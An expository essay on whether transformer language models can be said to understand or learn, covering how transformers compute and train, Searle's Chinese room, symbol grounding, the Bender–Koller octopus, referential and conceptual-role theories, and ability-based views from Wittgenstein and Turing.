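# What "understanding" and "learning" mean when said of transformer language models

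## What a transformer does, and what is being asked when we ask whether it understands

A transformer language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability of each word or piece of a word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Their users commonly say that a model has learned French or understands contract law. Others, often looking at the same transcripts, reply that a program that predicts text cannot understand anything. They disagree partly about what the models can do, but a good part of the dispute is about the words "learn" and "understand", which had settled uses long before these models existed.

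Fluent conversation once seemed a safe test of understanding. Descartes granted that people might build a machine that utters words, but he thought it inconceivable that one could give a fitting answer to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models now appear to do this. So it helps to begin by describing what the program computes, without assuming that it does or does not understand.

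### From text to a probability

The input to a language model is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The program first replaces each token with a long list of numbers, called a vector, and every later step is arithmetic on vectors.

The arithmetic happens in a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The units' outputs for a particular text are called activations. For example, a unit might have weights 0.5 and −1 and a function that replaces any negative sum with zero. Inputs of 4 and 1 give 2 − 1 = 1, so the activation is 1. Inputs of 2 and 3 give 1 − 3 = −2, so the activation is 0, although the weights are the same.

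An operation called attention sets the transformer apart from other neural networks. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner, "it" refers to the class, and to continue the passage sensibly, a network has to carry information from the position of "class" to later positions. For each token, the network computes a relevance score for every token before it, turns these scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes information from those tokens into the current token's vector in those proportions. Each layer runs several such operations, called attention heads, in parallel; one may link verbs to their subjects while another links pronouns to nouns. The weights determine how the network computes the proportions, which are activations and differ for every text.

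A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from tokens to output. It produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To generate text, the software picks one token, usually one of the most probable, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 forward passes.

### Training and use

The weights start out as random numbers, as the computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), and a network with random weights produces gibberish. Training is the repeated adjustment of the weights to make the predictions better. "Better" needs a measure, and for language models the measure is the loss on the next token:

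loss = −ln P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Here P is the probability that the network, given the tokens so far, assigned to the token that came next. Suppose the text so far is "To be or not to" and the next token is "be". If the network gave "be" a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, about 0.22. At a probability of 0.05 the loss is about 3.0, and at 1 it is zero. A network that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 on every token. The formula uses only the probability of the token that came next, so giving probability to a sensible alternative lowers the loss no more than giving it to a silly one. An optimisation algorithm changes the weights in small steps that lower the average loss, over millions or billions of examples.

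Developers train the model in two stages. Pretraining applies next-token prediction to a huge body of text and code, often trillions of words, and produces a base model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining then adjusts the weights further to make the model's output more helpful, honest and harmless, first using curated examples of prompts with good responses (fine-tuning) and then using responses that people have ranked.

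A question typed into a chatbot changes the model's activations, and through them its answer, but not its weights. A company may keep the conversation and train on it later, which would be a separate event. Much of the dispute over whether these models learn depends on this distinction, because training improves a model by changing its weights, while improvement within a conversation comes only from changes in its activations.

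The objective used to train a network does not fully describe what the network does, and posttraining optimises for other things besides prediction. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a network trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot reason or understand. Rejecting this argument does not show that a given model understands; to find that out, one has to study the trained network.

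### McDermott's warning

"Neural", "attention" and "learning" have all appeared above as technical terms, and each suggests a mind. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about this habit in a 1976 paper, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". Programmers of the time liked to label parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", and McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonics" for such labels. In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), he wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question", and that the person he is most likely to mislead is himself. McDermott's advice was to name the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

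One of his targets was the semantic network, a diagram of linked labels in which programmers of the period tried to store knowledge. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, retells the case. A program contains a node HAPPINESS, joined by an IS-A link to a node STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename the second node G1073, the program now holds the much less impressive claim that happiness is a G1073. If we rename every node, nobody can tell that the program was about happiness. All the apparent content came from the human reader's understanding of the English labels.

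A transformer fares better under the renaming. If we rename "attention" to "G0034", the description of proportional mixing still holds and the model's output is unchanged, because the arithmetic never depended on the label. But to meet the other half of McDermott's demand, someone still has to show that the mixing, or the whole network, does anything that deserves the name "understanding".

Mitchell extends the complaint from programs to tests. Researchers named one widely used set of language tasks the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and when a program scored above the human level on tests of this sort, journalists reported that a machine had outdone people at understanding language. She argues that the tests cover only very limited versions of the abilities they are named after, and that many of them let a program score well through statistical shortcuts. Her examples date from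 2021 and earlier, and the models have changed a great deal since, but naming a test after understanding still doesn't make it a measure of understanding. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common in work on language models and becoming more so.

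McDermott's test also catches the opposite mistake, in which someone labels the model "autocomplete" and concludes from that name that it has no access to meaning. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats "they think like humans" and "they do not understand anything" as opposite forms of the same error. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a workable policy under which writers can use human terms as shorthand if they state the scope of those terms and keep comparisons of function separate from claims about underlying capacities.

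### Senses of "understand"

The word "understand" covers several things that need to be distinguished, including following a language, grasping a fact and understanding why the fact holds. Each of these can occur without at least one of the others. Someone who knows no English can't follow the sentence "Ice floats on water," but may still know that ice floats. A child may know it from watching a glass of lemonade and have no idea why it happens. To understand why is to see that water expands as it freezes, that ice is therefore less dense than the water around it, and that a solid denser than its own liquid would sink.

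Understanding a person is another sense of the word. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes a way to judge from a system's answers whether it understands a subject, sets aside this sense, in which people show that they understand someone's sorrow by a kind look or an embrace. It also sets aside the sense in which a dog that obeys understands a command. It is at least plausible that understanding someone's grief requires knowing what grief feels like, whereas understanding ice requires no such experience.

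Most of the serious dispute about language models concerns understanding why, which this report calls "intellectual understanding". The term has no fixed technical meaning. Here it means a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, as distinct from shared feeling and from memorised facts. That is close to where many philosophers start. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review, starts from the commonsense idea that to understand something is to see how it hangs together. It cites the philosopher James Woodward, for whom "seeing" comes down to being able to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. A student who can say what would happen to the ice in salt water has more of it than one who can only repeat the word "density".

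The definition does not explain "grasp", and there is no agreement on what it means. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "understanding" has no universally accepted rigorous definition, and that the same model can count as understanding on one account and not on another. Keyon Vafa, who tests what such models have picked up about the world, said in the Harvard Gazette that there is "definitely no consensus" on the question.

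### System and target

Chen and colleagues leave the definition of understanding open and propose that every claim about machine understanding take the form "S understands T", with the system S and the target T both specified. Specifying S matters because a surprising number of disagreements turn out to involve two different systems. They distinguish four levels at which someone might specify S.

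| Level | What S is | A question about machines | A human parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | A kind of architecture or technique, before anyone builds and trains a particular example | Do transformer language models understand language? | Do human beings understand language? |
| Trained system | A particular model after training, with its weights frozen | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? | Do graduates of a certain language institute understand English? |
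| Embedded system | A trained model plus resources available while it runs, such as tools, the internet or a person's step-by-step prompts | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems, given such prompts? | Do graduates with pencil and paper understand first-order logic? |
| Distributed system | Models, people and resources taken as one unit | Do GPT-4 and the person prompting it, as a unit, understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

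Suppose a model multiplies long numbers unreliably by itself but gets them right when it can use a calculator. A critic who tests the model alone and an admirer who tests it with the calculator will correctly report opposite results. At the fourth level, the understanding need not be in any single component. Commercial products make the levels even harder to tell apart, because what a company presents as one model may route different questions to different models, and outsiders may be unable to tell.

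The list is not exhaustive, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it omits a network together with the training procedure that is changing its weights. The omission may not matter much for "understand", but it matters for "learn", because a network with frozen weights and a network in training are very different candidates for having learned something.

We also need to specify what the model is supposed to understand. "Language" could mean the meanings of words, English syntax, or what a speaker is hinting at. Researchers can test even syntax in small parts. For instance, they compare the probabilities that a model gives to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". A preference for "are" is some evidence that the model's predictions depend on the subject of the sentence and not just the nearest noun, but it is weak evidence that the model understands locks.

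### A table and a formula

Once S and T are specified, we still need to distinguish the facts that make it true that S understands T from those that merely indicate it, as a fever indicates an infection. Chen and colleagues illustrate this difference with two imaginary programs. Each takes a number of seconds and returns the distance an object falls in that time.

The first program, LOOK-UP, holds a finite table of observed distances, one for each of a set of times. The second, EQUATION, computes

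d = ½ × g × t²

where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds it returns 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, whereas the observations in the table include its effects, so on the times that the table covers LOOK-UP can be the more accurate of the two. In the example, LOOK-UP answers 83 per cent of an assessment correctly and EQUATION 76 per cent.

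"Dr Benchmark" and "Dr Decode" disagree about which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because he thinks performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because its formula represents how distance depends on time, which LOOK-UP's table contains at best implicitly. She treats the test score as only indirect evidence of understanding. They agree on every fact about the programs, so running the same test again could not settle their disagreement.

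A different test might favour EQUATION. If the examiners ask for the distance at 2.5 seconds and the table has no entry for that time, LOOK-UP returns nothing, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. Suppose they add 100 questions about times missing from the table to the original 100. If EQUATION keeps its rate of 76 per cent, it gets 152 of the 200 right, while LOOK-UP gets 83, or 41.5 per cent. The first ranking therefore depended on which questions the examiners chose. Someone who holds that understanding is an ability can still favour EQUATION, provided they count handling new cases as part of that ability.

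LOOK-UP still has some merit, because its entries may be real measurements, which would tie it to actual objects falling through the Earth's atmosphere. EQUATION is strictly false of any object that falls through air, and philosophers disagree about whether that counts against it. Some hold that idealisations such as the frictionless plane help people understand because they are idealised. Others reply that any understanding they give comes from their true parts.

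Chen and colleagues sort the possible answers into two families. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in what the system has inside it, such as a representation of how the parts of T depend on one another ("model" here means a model of T, not a language model). On ability-based accounts, it consists in what the system can do. Either kind of account can also require that the system acquired its structure or ability through the right kind of contact with T, or that it has some relevant experience. A benchmark score can be part of the understanding itself only on an ability-based account, because on a model-based account it is at most evidence of the system's internal structure.

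The bar examination, which law graduates take to qualify for practice, shows why this matters outside philosophy. Examiners accept a high score as evidence of legal understanding because people who score well usually also have knowledge, experience and the ability to handle cases that were not on the paper. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored within the top 10 per cent, according to the figure Chen and colleagues cite. It had no experience of legal practice, and it remained to be shown whether it had the same ability to handle new cases. The inference from score to understanding relies on facts about human candidates, so applying it to a model requires the corresponding facts about the model.

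## The view that processing text cannot amount to understanding

Some philosophers and linguists would deny that a model understands law even if researchers established everything about it that bar examiners can take for granted about a law graduate, including the ability to handle new cases. The model receives and produces strings of symbols, and in their view nothing in that process connects the symbols with contracts, courts or anything else in the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided on the question. The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument against such understanding decades before transformers existed.

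### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, discussed a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader who is asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some people in artificial intelligence claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

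To test the claim, Searle imagines himself doing the program's work. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols to other symbols by their shapes alone. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they call the symbols he hands back answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker. He also answers questions in English about English stories, and those answers are just as good. The difference is that he understands the English ones. His argument comes to this:

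1. The man in the room runs the same program as the computer.
2. The man does not understand the Chinese stories.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding, anyone who ran it would understand.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding.

The argument doesn't depend on Schank's program, since a person could follow any set of formal rules without understanding what the symbols mean. Searle borrows terms from linguistics to say that the symbols in the room have a syntax (shapes and rules for arranging them) but no semantics (meaning) for the man.

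Searle denies only that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program. He says that machines can think, because brains are machines, and that an artificial machine might think too if it had the relevant causal powers of a brain. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands English well, French less well and German even less, but he puts the computer's understanding at zero.

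Searle meant his argument to apply to a simulated brain as well as to a list of rules about restaurants, so pointing out that a transformer is a neural network doesn't answer it. He considered a program that copies the neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain, and replaced it with a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Neither the man nor the pipes, he says, would understand Chinese. A transformer fits the thought experiment more easily than a brain does, because a forward pass is arithmetic that a person could do with a pencil. A model with 7 billion weights needs roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so at one operation a second the man would take more than 400 years to produce a single token. This doesn't refute an argument about what is possible in principle, but it means that nobody has experienced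 the situation in which the lack of understanding is supposed to be obvious.

### The systems reply

The most common objection is that the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the man is only one part of it. In the form that Chen and colleagues propose, "S understands T", the man is one S and the whole room is another. The man does the job of a computer's processor, which nobody thinks understands Chinese by itself.

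Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the symbols and does every calculation in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still understands no Chinese, so the system doesn't either. A defender may say that the memorised program forms a second subsystem inside the man, separate from the one that understands English. Searle replies that the two are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He argues that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. If they were enough, he adds, we might have to say that a stomach understands, since it too can be described as processing information.

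The inference from the man's lack of understanding to the system's is weaker than it looks. If he memorised rules for shuffling numbers that, unknown to him, encoded chess positions and moves, the procedure he carried out could play strong chess even though he couldn't say how a knight moves. So a procedure inside a person can do something that the person, when asked, cannot. Searle could reply that it counts as chess only for people outside who read the numbers as moves. But he would then be assuming that symbols in a program get their meaning only from outside interpreters, which the thought experiment was supposed to give us a reason to believe.

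The systems reply shows that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the whole system understands it, but it doesn't show that the system does understand. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) therefore treats the Chinese room as the task of explaining how a system can understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator does not. Doing so requires a theory of where meaning comes from, if only to show why a stomach doesn't understand anything.

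### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepted Searle's conclusion about pure symbol manipulation and tried to identify what it lacked. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asks how the meanings of symbols could belong to the system itself rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as the meanings in a book are.

Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad grants that cryptologists have managed something like this with ancient languages, but they already had a first language and knew the world that the texts were about. He thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a first language this way, and that a system made purely of symbols would face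 that harder task.

His solution starts with the senses. A person who sees horses forms internal copies of the shapes they cast on the eye, which are enough for judging how alike two horses look. To call something a horse, the person must also learn which features separate horses from donkeys and anything else one might mistake for a horse. This learning produces a feature detector, and the word "horse" attaches to its output. Once some words have meaning in this way, definitions can give meaning to others. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and may then recognise the first zebra they see.

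*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how large the starting vocabulary has to be. The regress stops if enough words get their meaning from another source, so even on Harnad's view a learner could get a great deal from text. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Harnad, unlike Searle, hopes to solve the grounding problem and proposes a way to do so.

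Whether the symbol grounding problem applies to transformers is less clear than people usually assume. Harnad's 1990 definition of a symbol system is strict, and he held that neural networks do not meet it, because their patterns of connection do not combine and recombine according to a formal syntax. But turning tokens into vectors does not by itself connect the word "horse" to horses, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that an analogous problem arises for models trained only on text. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) maintains that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding. He is surprised by how well it performs without it, and suggests that regularities in language itself, which appear only at very large scale, may be helping.

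### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller brought the denial to language models in a 2020 paper, "Climbing towards NLU" (natural language understanding). They began with definitions. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve by using an expression, and it usually concerns something outside language. Meaning is then a relation between the two:

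M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, so M is a set of pairs (e, i) in which people can use expression e to convey intent i. To understand is to recover i given e. On this account, communicative intent is distinct from a sentence's standing meaning, which is the same in every use. "It's cold in here" has one standing meaning, but a speaker may intend it as a request to close the window.

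On this view, a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it is given. Its training data contains a huge number of expressions but not the intents people used them to convey. Since those intents concern things outside the text, nothing in the text determines which intent goes with which expression.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting what each person will say. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It can make small talk, and it can send back suitable praise when the other person describes building a coconut catapult. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks she has. The octopus can't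 help her because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

This story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about what meaning is. The prediction has held up badly for language models, since current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. They can do so partly because their training text includes a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus had heard only two people talking. The claim about meaning survives, because Bender and Koller say that even a reply that satisfies the woman may get its meaning entirely from her reading of it. No transcript can refute or support this claim, which depends on whether their definition of meaning is the right one.

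### Meaning from a word's relations to other words

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) dispute Bender and Koller's assumption that reference, the link from a word to things in the world, is the key to meaning. "Justice" has no object to point at, and a perpetual motion machine cannot exist, yet both terms mean something to us. People also used "the morning star" and "the evening star" for a long time without knowing that both refer to Venus, so terms with the same reference can differ in meaning.

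Their best example is the postage stamp. Everyone can picture a small paper rectangle, but a country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all the things that could be a stamp, so acquaintance with those things can't fix the concept. In each case, roughly, you pay for the thing and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. When credit cards were introduced, nobody had to learn separately that they could buy stamps with one.

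On this account, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of the equation f = m × a. Most people could not say what force or mass ultimately is, but they know how force, mass and acceleration depend on one another, so the equation means something to them. Knowing these relations comes close to what this report calls intellectual understanding. The octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as how a coconut looks, but that need not make the word meaningless to it. People once lacked part of the role of "water", because they did not know that it was H₂O, and the word still meant something to them.

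The theory applies to language models only if text carries these relations. Piantadosi and Hill argue that it can, because people with such concepts wrote the text. An astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from records of the moon's movement because gravity produced the movement. They also cite a 1980 result in which Packard and colleagues recovered the geometry of a multidimensional system from a series of measurements along only one dimension. This shows that a limited record can preserve much about what produced it, but not that next-token prediction recovers human concepts. Piantadosi and Hill call that an empirical question and say the evidence so far is partly favourable.

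In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) argues that a model needs some record of what kinds of things there are to infer that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle. He thinks it would be odd to call that record syntax, and calls it inferential semantics. He thinks even Searle's followers would concede this if pressed, and takes the real dispute to be about reference. This reading is probably too generous to Searle, who said that the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which. It seems fair to Bender and Koller, since their central example is an octopus that can't tell what its words are about.

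### Reference through the people who wrote the text

A model's words might refer to things the model has never had any contact with. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that names work this way for people. Someone names a thing, and the name passes down a chain of speakers who pick it up in conversation. Cappelen and Dever explain in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that a speaker can use the word "zebra" to talk about zebras by belonging to a chain that began with zebras, even if it began before the speaker was born.

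Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to language models. They give the example of Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Peano when he reads a sentence crediting Peano with the proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved this, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false. Yet if Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so he must be referring to him. He needs neither contact with Peano nor accurate information about him to do this. A language model also picked up "Peano" from people who use the name for Peano, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's uses of it refer to him for the same reason.

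If this is right, Harnad's regress can end without the model having senses of its own. But as Mandelkern and Linzen say, they ask only whether a model's words refer, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between form and meaning. Both sides could be correct, because words can refer even when the thing that contains them understands nothing, as "Peano" does in a printed encyclopedia.

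Søgaard similarly objects that if being in the right causal chain were enough for understanding, a model would qualify even if it had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops. He also compares two models trained on the same text, which includes the sentence "Benny slams the door". One predicts "door" because of its association with slamming, the other because of its association with Benny. Their causal histories are the same, but the first seems to understand the sentence better.

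Others doubt that the chain is enough even for reference. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that facts outside a speaker's head help determine what the speaker refers to, but denies that this makes the speaker's intentions irrelevant. Luke can intend to talk about whoever "Peano" names while knowing nothing else about him. If reference needs that intention, anyone who claims that a language model refers has to show that it has one. Piantadosi and Hill think a model's output can come from an internal representation of what the sentence is to express, which would be an intention in a modest sense. They also think models probably do some implicit planning, but settling whether a model does requires looking inside it.

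### Laying the map of words over the map of images

A third reply to the denial appeals to structure. The pattern of distances among many word vectors might resemble the pattern of likenesses among the things the words name, even though the vector for "dog" is nothing like a dog. Suppose that in a text model the vector for "dog" lies 2 units from "wolf" and 5 from "car", while "wolf" and "car" lie 6 apart. Suppose also that an image model has vectors for three unlabelled kinds of picture, at distances of 4, 10 and 12. Doubling the first set of distances gives the second, and only one way of pairing the words with the kinds of picture makes every distance fit. In this toy case, we can tell from the structure alone which pictures show dogs.

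Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, looked for such a resemblance in real models. They reasoned that if language models have no connection to the world, their representations should be unrelated to those of models trained on images. They compared four families of language models (BERT, GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2) with three kinds of vision model (ResNet, SegFormer and MAE), and found that the language models' representations partly converge towards the same structure as the vision models'. How well they match depends on how common a word is, how many meanings it has, and how widely its representations are dispersed.

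The convergence is hard to explain if text contains only habits of word order. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that language models already understand language in an elementary sense, because large bodies of text mirror the world. Søgaard adds that researchers have matched the word vectors of two languages well enough to extract a bilingual dictionary without using any known word translations. He argues that this would not have worked if the models had learned only syntax, or only relations among the words of one language.

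Both results leave some room for doubt. The convergence is only partial, so many words do not line up. Vision models trained on pictures with human labels may also have absorbed some structure from those labels, in which case part of the match would be between language and language. A match between two languages does not by itself connect either one to the world. Søgaard claims only "weak" referential semantics, in which a model's representations line up with some other representation of the world, such as an image model's or a recording of brain activity. The strong kind would be reference to the world itself.

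An objection to any theory of this sort goes back to the mathematician Max Newman in 1928. If we are free to choose the relations, we can find a matching structure in almost any collection of enough objects, so we learn almost nothing from a match alone. Drew McDermott's complaint about the program whose nodes a reader could rename is a special case of this objection. Søgaard answers that researchers are not free to choose, because they use relations that people recognise, such as one thing being a kind of another, and a fixed measure of distance between vectors. He also requires the relations to cover a sizeable share of everyday concepts, because two or three nodes will fit anything.

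Even if the two maps match well, however, the model might not use the match. A researcher who aligns the maps has learned what the words are about, but the text model itself has no access to the images. The philosopher Nicholas Shea therefore asks whether the system uses the correspondence and whether the correspondence explains the system's success. Søgaard thinks both are true of language models. They draw analogies by adding and subtracting vectors, and models whose vectors match other languages or databases of facts more closely tend to do better on tasks. Frances Egan, another philosopher, objects that whether a correspondence counts as the explanation depends partly on which explanation people find convenient, which she considers a poor basis for saying what a system's states are about.

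### Images, tools and human feedback

Many current models learn from pictures as well as text, so Bender and Koller's conclusion, which concerns training on form alone, doesn't cover them. A model that can find the coconut in a photograph does what Piantadosi and Hill say the octopus can't. It also meets part of Harnad's requirement, since it can tell horses from donkeys by their features and attach the right word to each. But Harnad warned that connecting a camera to a finished symbol system isn't enough to ground it. By his standard, it matters whether a model's words depend on what it learned from images or whether developers added an image component to an already complete language model.

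Searle argued that adding a camera and limbs to a computer would not give it understanding. He imagined himself inside a robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from a television camera and some that he hands out drive the motors. He doesn't know this, and he still only matches symbols by their shapes. The same argument would apply to a transformer that processes images, because they also reach it as numbers.

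Tools let a model act and receive the results. A model that looks up the temperature in Oslo gives an answer that depends causally on a thermometer there, and a model that runs its own code receives information about whether the code worked. According to Piantadosi and Hill, the abilities that even models with images lacked in 2022 included simulating how one's own behaviour affects one's surroundings. Practice with tools could in principle supply some of this ability, depending on when the practice occurs. If developers train the model on the results of its actions, those results shape its weights. If the model only calls the tool while answering a question, the link to Oslo belongs to the combination of model and tool, which Chen and colleagues call an embedded system.

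Some philosophers think that feedback from people is decisive for understanding. Patrick Butlin has argued that chatbots can come to share our concepts because they rely on the people they talk to and can be corrected by them. Søgaard objects by imagining a language model already so good at dialogue that further training leaves every weight unchanged. The model before that training and the chatbot after it are then identical, and he finds it absurd that only the chatbot is supposed to understand. Someone who thinks reference depends on causal chains can more easily accept that the two differ in reference, since a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history. It is harder to accept that they differ in understanding, if understanding is supposed to show in what a system can do.

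### What each side has to assume

Searle needs the premise that no formal process is sufficient for meaning, whatever its inputs. Since he allows the room to give perfect answers, no test score could count against him, and neither could a discovery about the structure of a model's vectors. He does regard it as an empirical question which physical processes can produce understanding. If neuroscientists found that only the pattern of signalling in the brain matters, and not the chemistry that carries it, his position would be much harder to hold. (He included consciousness in later versions of the argument, and whether understanding requires it is a separate dispute.)

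Bender and Koller assume that meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, and that text contains too little information to recover that relation. Researchers can test the second assumption by training a model on text alone and then counting how many labelled examples it needs to match new words to colours, pictures or sounds. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Patel and Pavlick in which language models needed only a few examples to align their structure with real-world structure. If that held across many domains, it would be hard to maintain that the relation was missing from the text, and more plausible that the text lacked only a few labels. If models needed thousands of examples for each new domain, the evidence would favour Bender and Koller.

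The conceptual-role theorist requires the relations to be the right ones, and a model can fail this requirement. For example, a model could be told about a country where the recipient pays for the stamp, then asked who loses money when a letter goes missing. If its answers to many such questions do not change together, it lacks the conceptual role of "stamp", however well it defines the word. The causal theorist, by contrast, holds that a word's history settles what it refers to, and no experiment on the model's answers would show that the history was wrong.

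Søgaard combines the last two kinds of theory. He thinks that structure most naturally fixes the meaning of colour words, while chains of speakers fix that of proper names. The question would then need to be asked separately for each kind of word. He leaves open whether the statistics of text are enough for words such as "here", whose reference changes with the speaker's position.

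## The view that understanding is an ability shown in use

Some philosophers think Searle misuses the word "understand" when he denies that the man in the room understands Chinese, even though the man's answers are perfect. We say that a pupil understands fractions once she can add them, explain why the denominators have to match, and work out how much flour goes into half a recipe, and we don't first ask what is going on inside her head.

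On the ability view, to understand something is to be able to do certain things with it. Someone understands why ice floats if they can use the word "density" appropriately, explain the floating to a child, say what would happen if water shrank as it froze, and apply the same idea to a hot-air balloon. Chen and colleagues mention other abilities that philosophers have proposed, such as making predictions and weighing rival explanations. They also give a reason to focus on abilities rather than inner states. If research showed that a person's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the person kept misapplying it, we would hesitate to say that they understood the law.

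### Wittgenstein and Turing

The view owes much to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that in a large class of cases, though not all, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Others have extended this idea to understanding, holding that a person understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts. Wittgenstein denied that this requires any particular representation in the head.

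The philosopher Reto Gubelmann applies these ideas to language models in *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks*. He takes up Wittgenstein's remarks on how we judge whether a pupil can read. We listen to her read a variety of texts, including some that she can't have learned by heart, and if she says the right words, she can read. Examining her brain would not be a better test, because to find out which brain processes go with reading, a scientist would first have to learn which pupils can read by listening to them. Gubelmann uses the same point against Searle's claim that understanding requires the causal powers of a brain. Even if brains do produce understanding, we identify it by what people can do, so it remains open whether something without a brain could meet the same criteria.

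In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a human being. The judge has five minutes and may raise any subject, so the machine may have to respond to an argument, a joke and a request for a poem. Turing was asking about intelligence, so treating his test as a test of understanding goes beyond what he proposed. But his test also treats intelligence as an ability shown in use, since the judge sees only what the machine does with words.

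### Flexibility

One of Gubelmann's two conditions for understanding a language is that the system performs properly linguistic tasks about as well as people do. He explains "properly linguistic" with an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. An ape that presses a button marked "banana" succeeds if it gets a banana, and we can describe that success without mentioning language. Translating a sentence is a properly linguistic task because we can't say what makes a translation correct without talking about what the words mean.

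The other condition is flexibility. We wouldn't say that a program understands Chinese if it translates superbly from Chinese into English but produces gibberish in the other direction and can't answer a simple question about a Chinese text. A human translator might also need time to get used to answering such questions, so Gubelmann allows a model some extra training for a new task. If the translator still couldn't answer them after a lot of practice, we would begin to suspect that she had memorised a huge number of texts.

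Using evidence up to December 2022, Gubelmann concluded that transformer language models did not yet understand language but that similar models might. His main example was BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. When the psycholinguist Allyson Ettinger asked BERT to complete "A robin is a …" and "A robin is not a …", it made nearly the same predictions for both. BERT also needed separate fine-tuning for each kind of task, whereas a person can switch from debating to joking without any. Gubelmann saw signs in GPT-3 that neither problem was permanent. It seemed to handle negation, and it could write sonnets and occasionally computer programs without fine-tuning.

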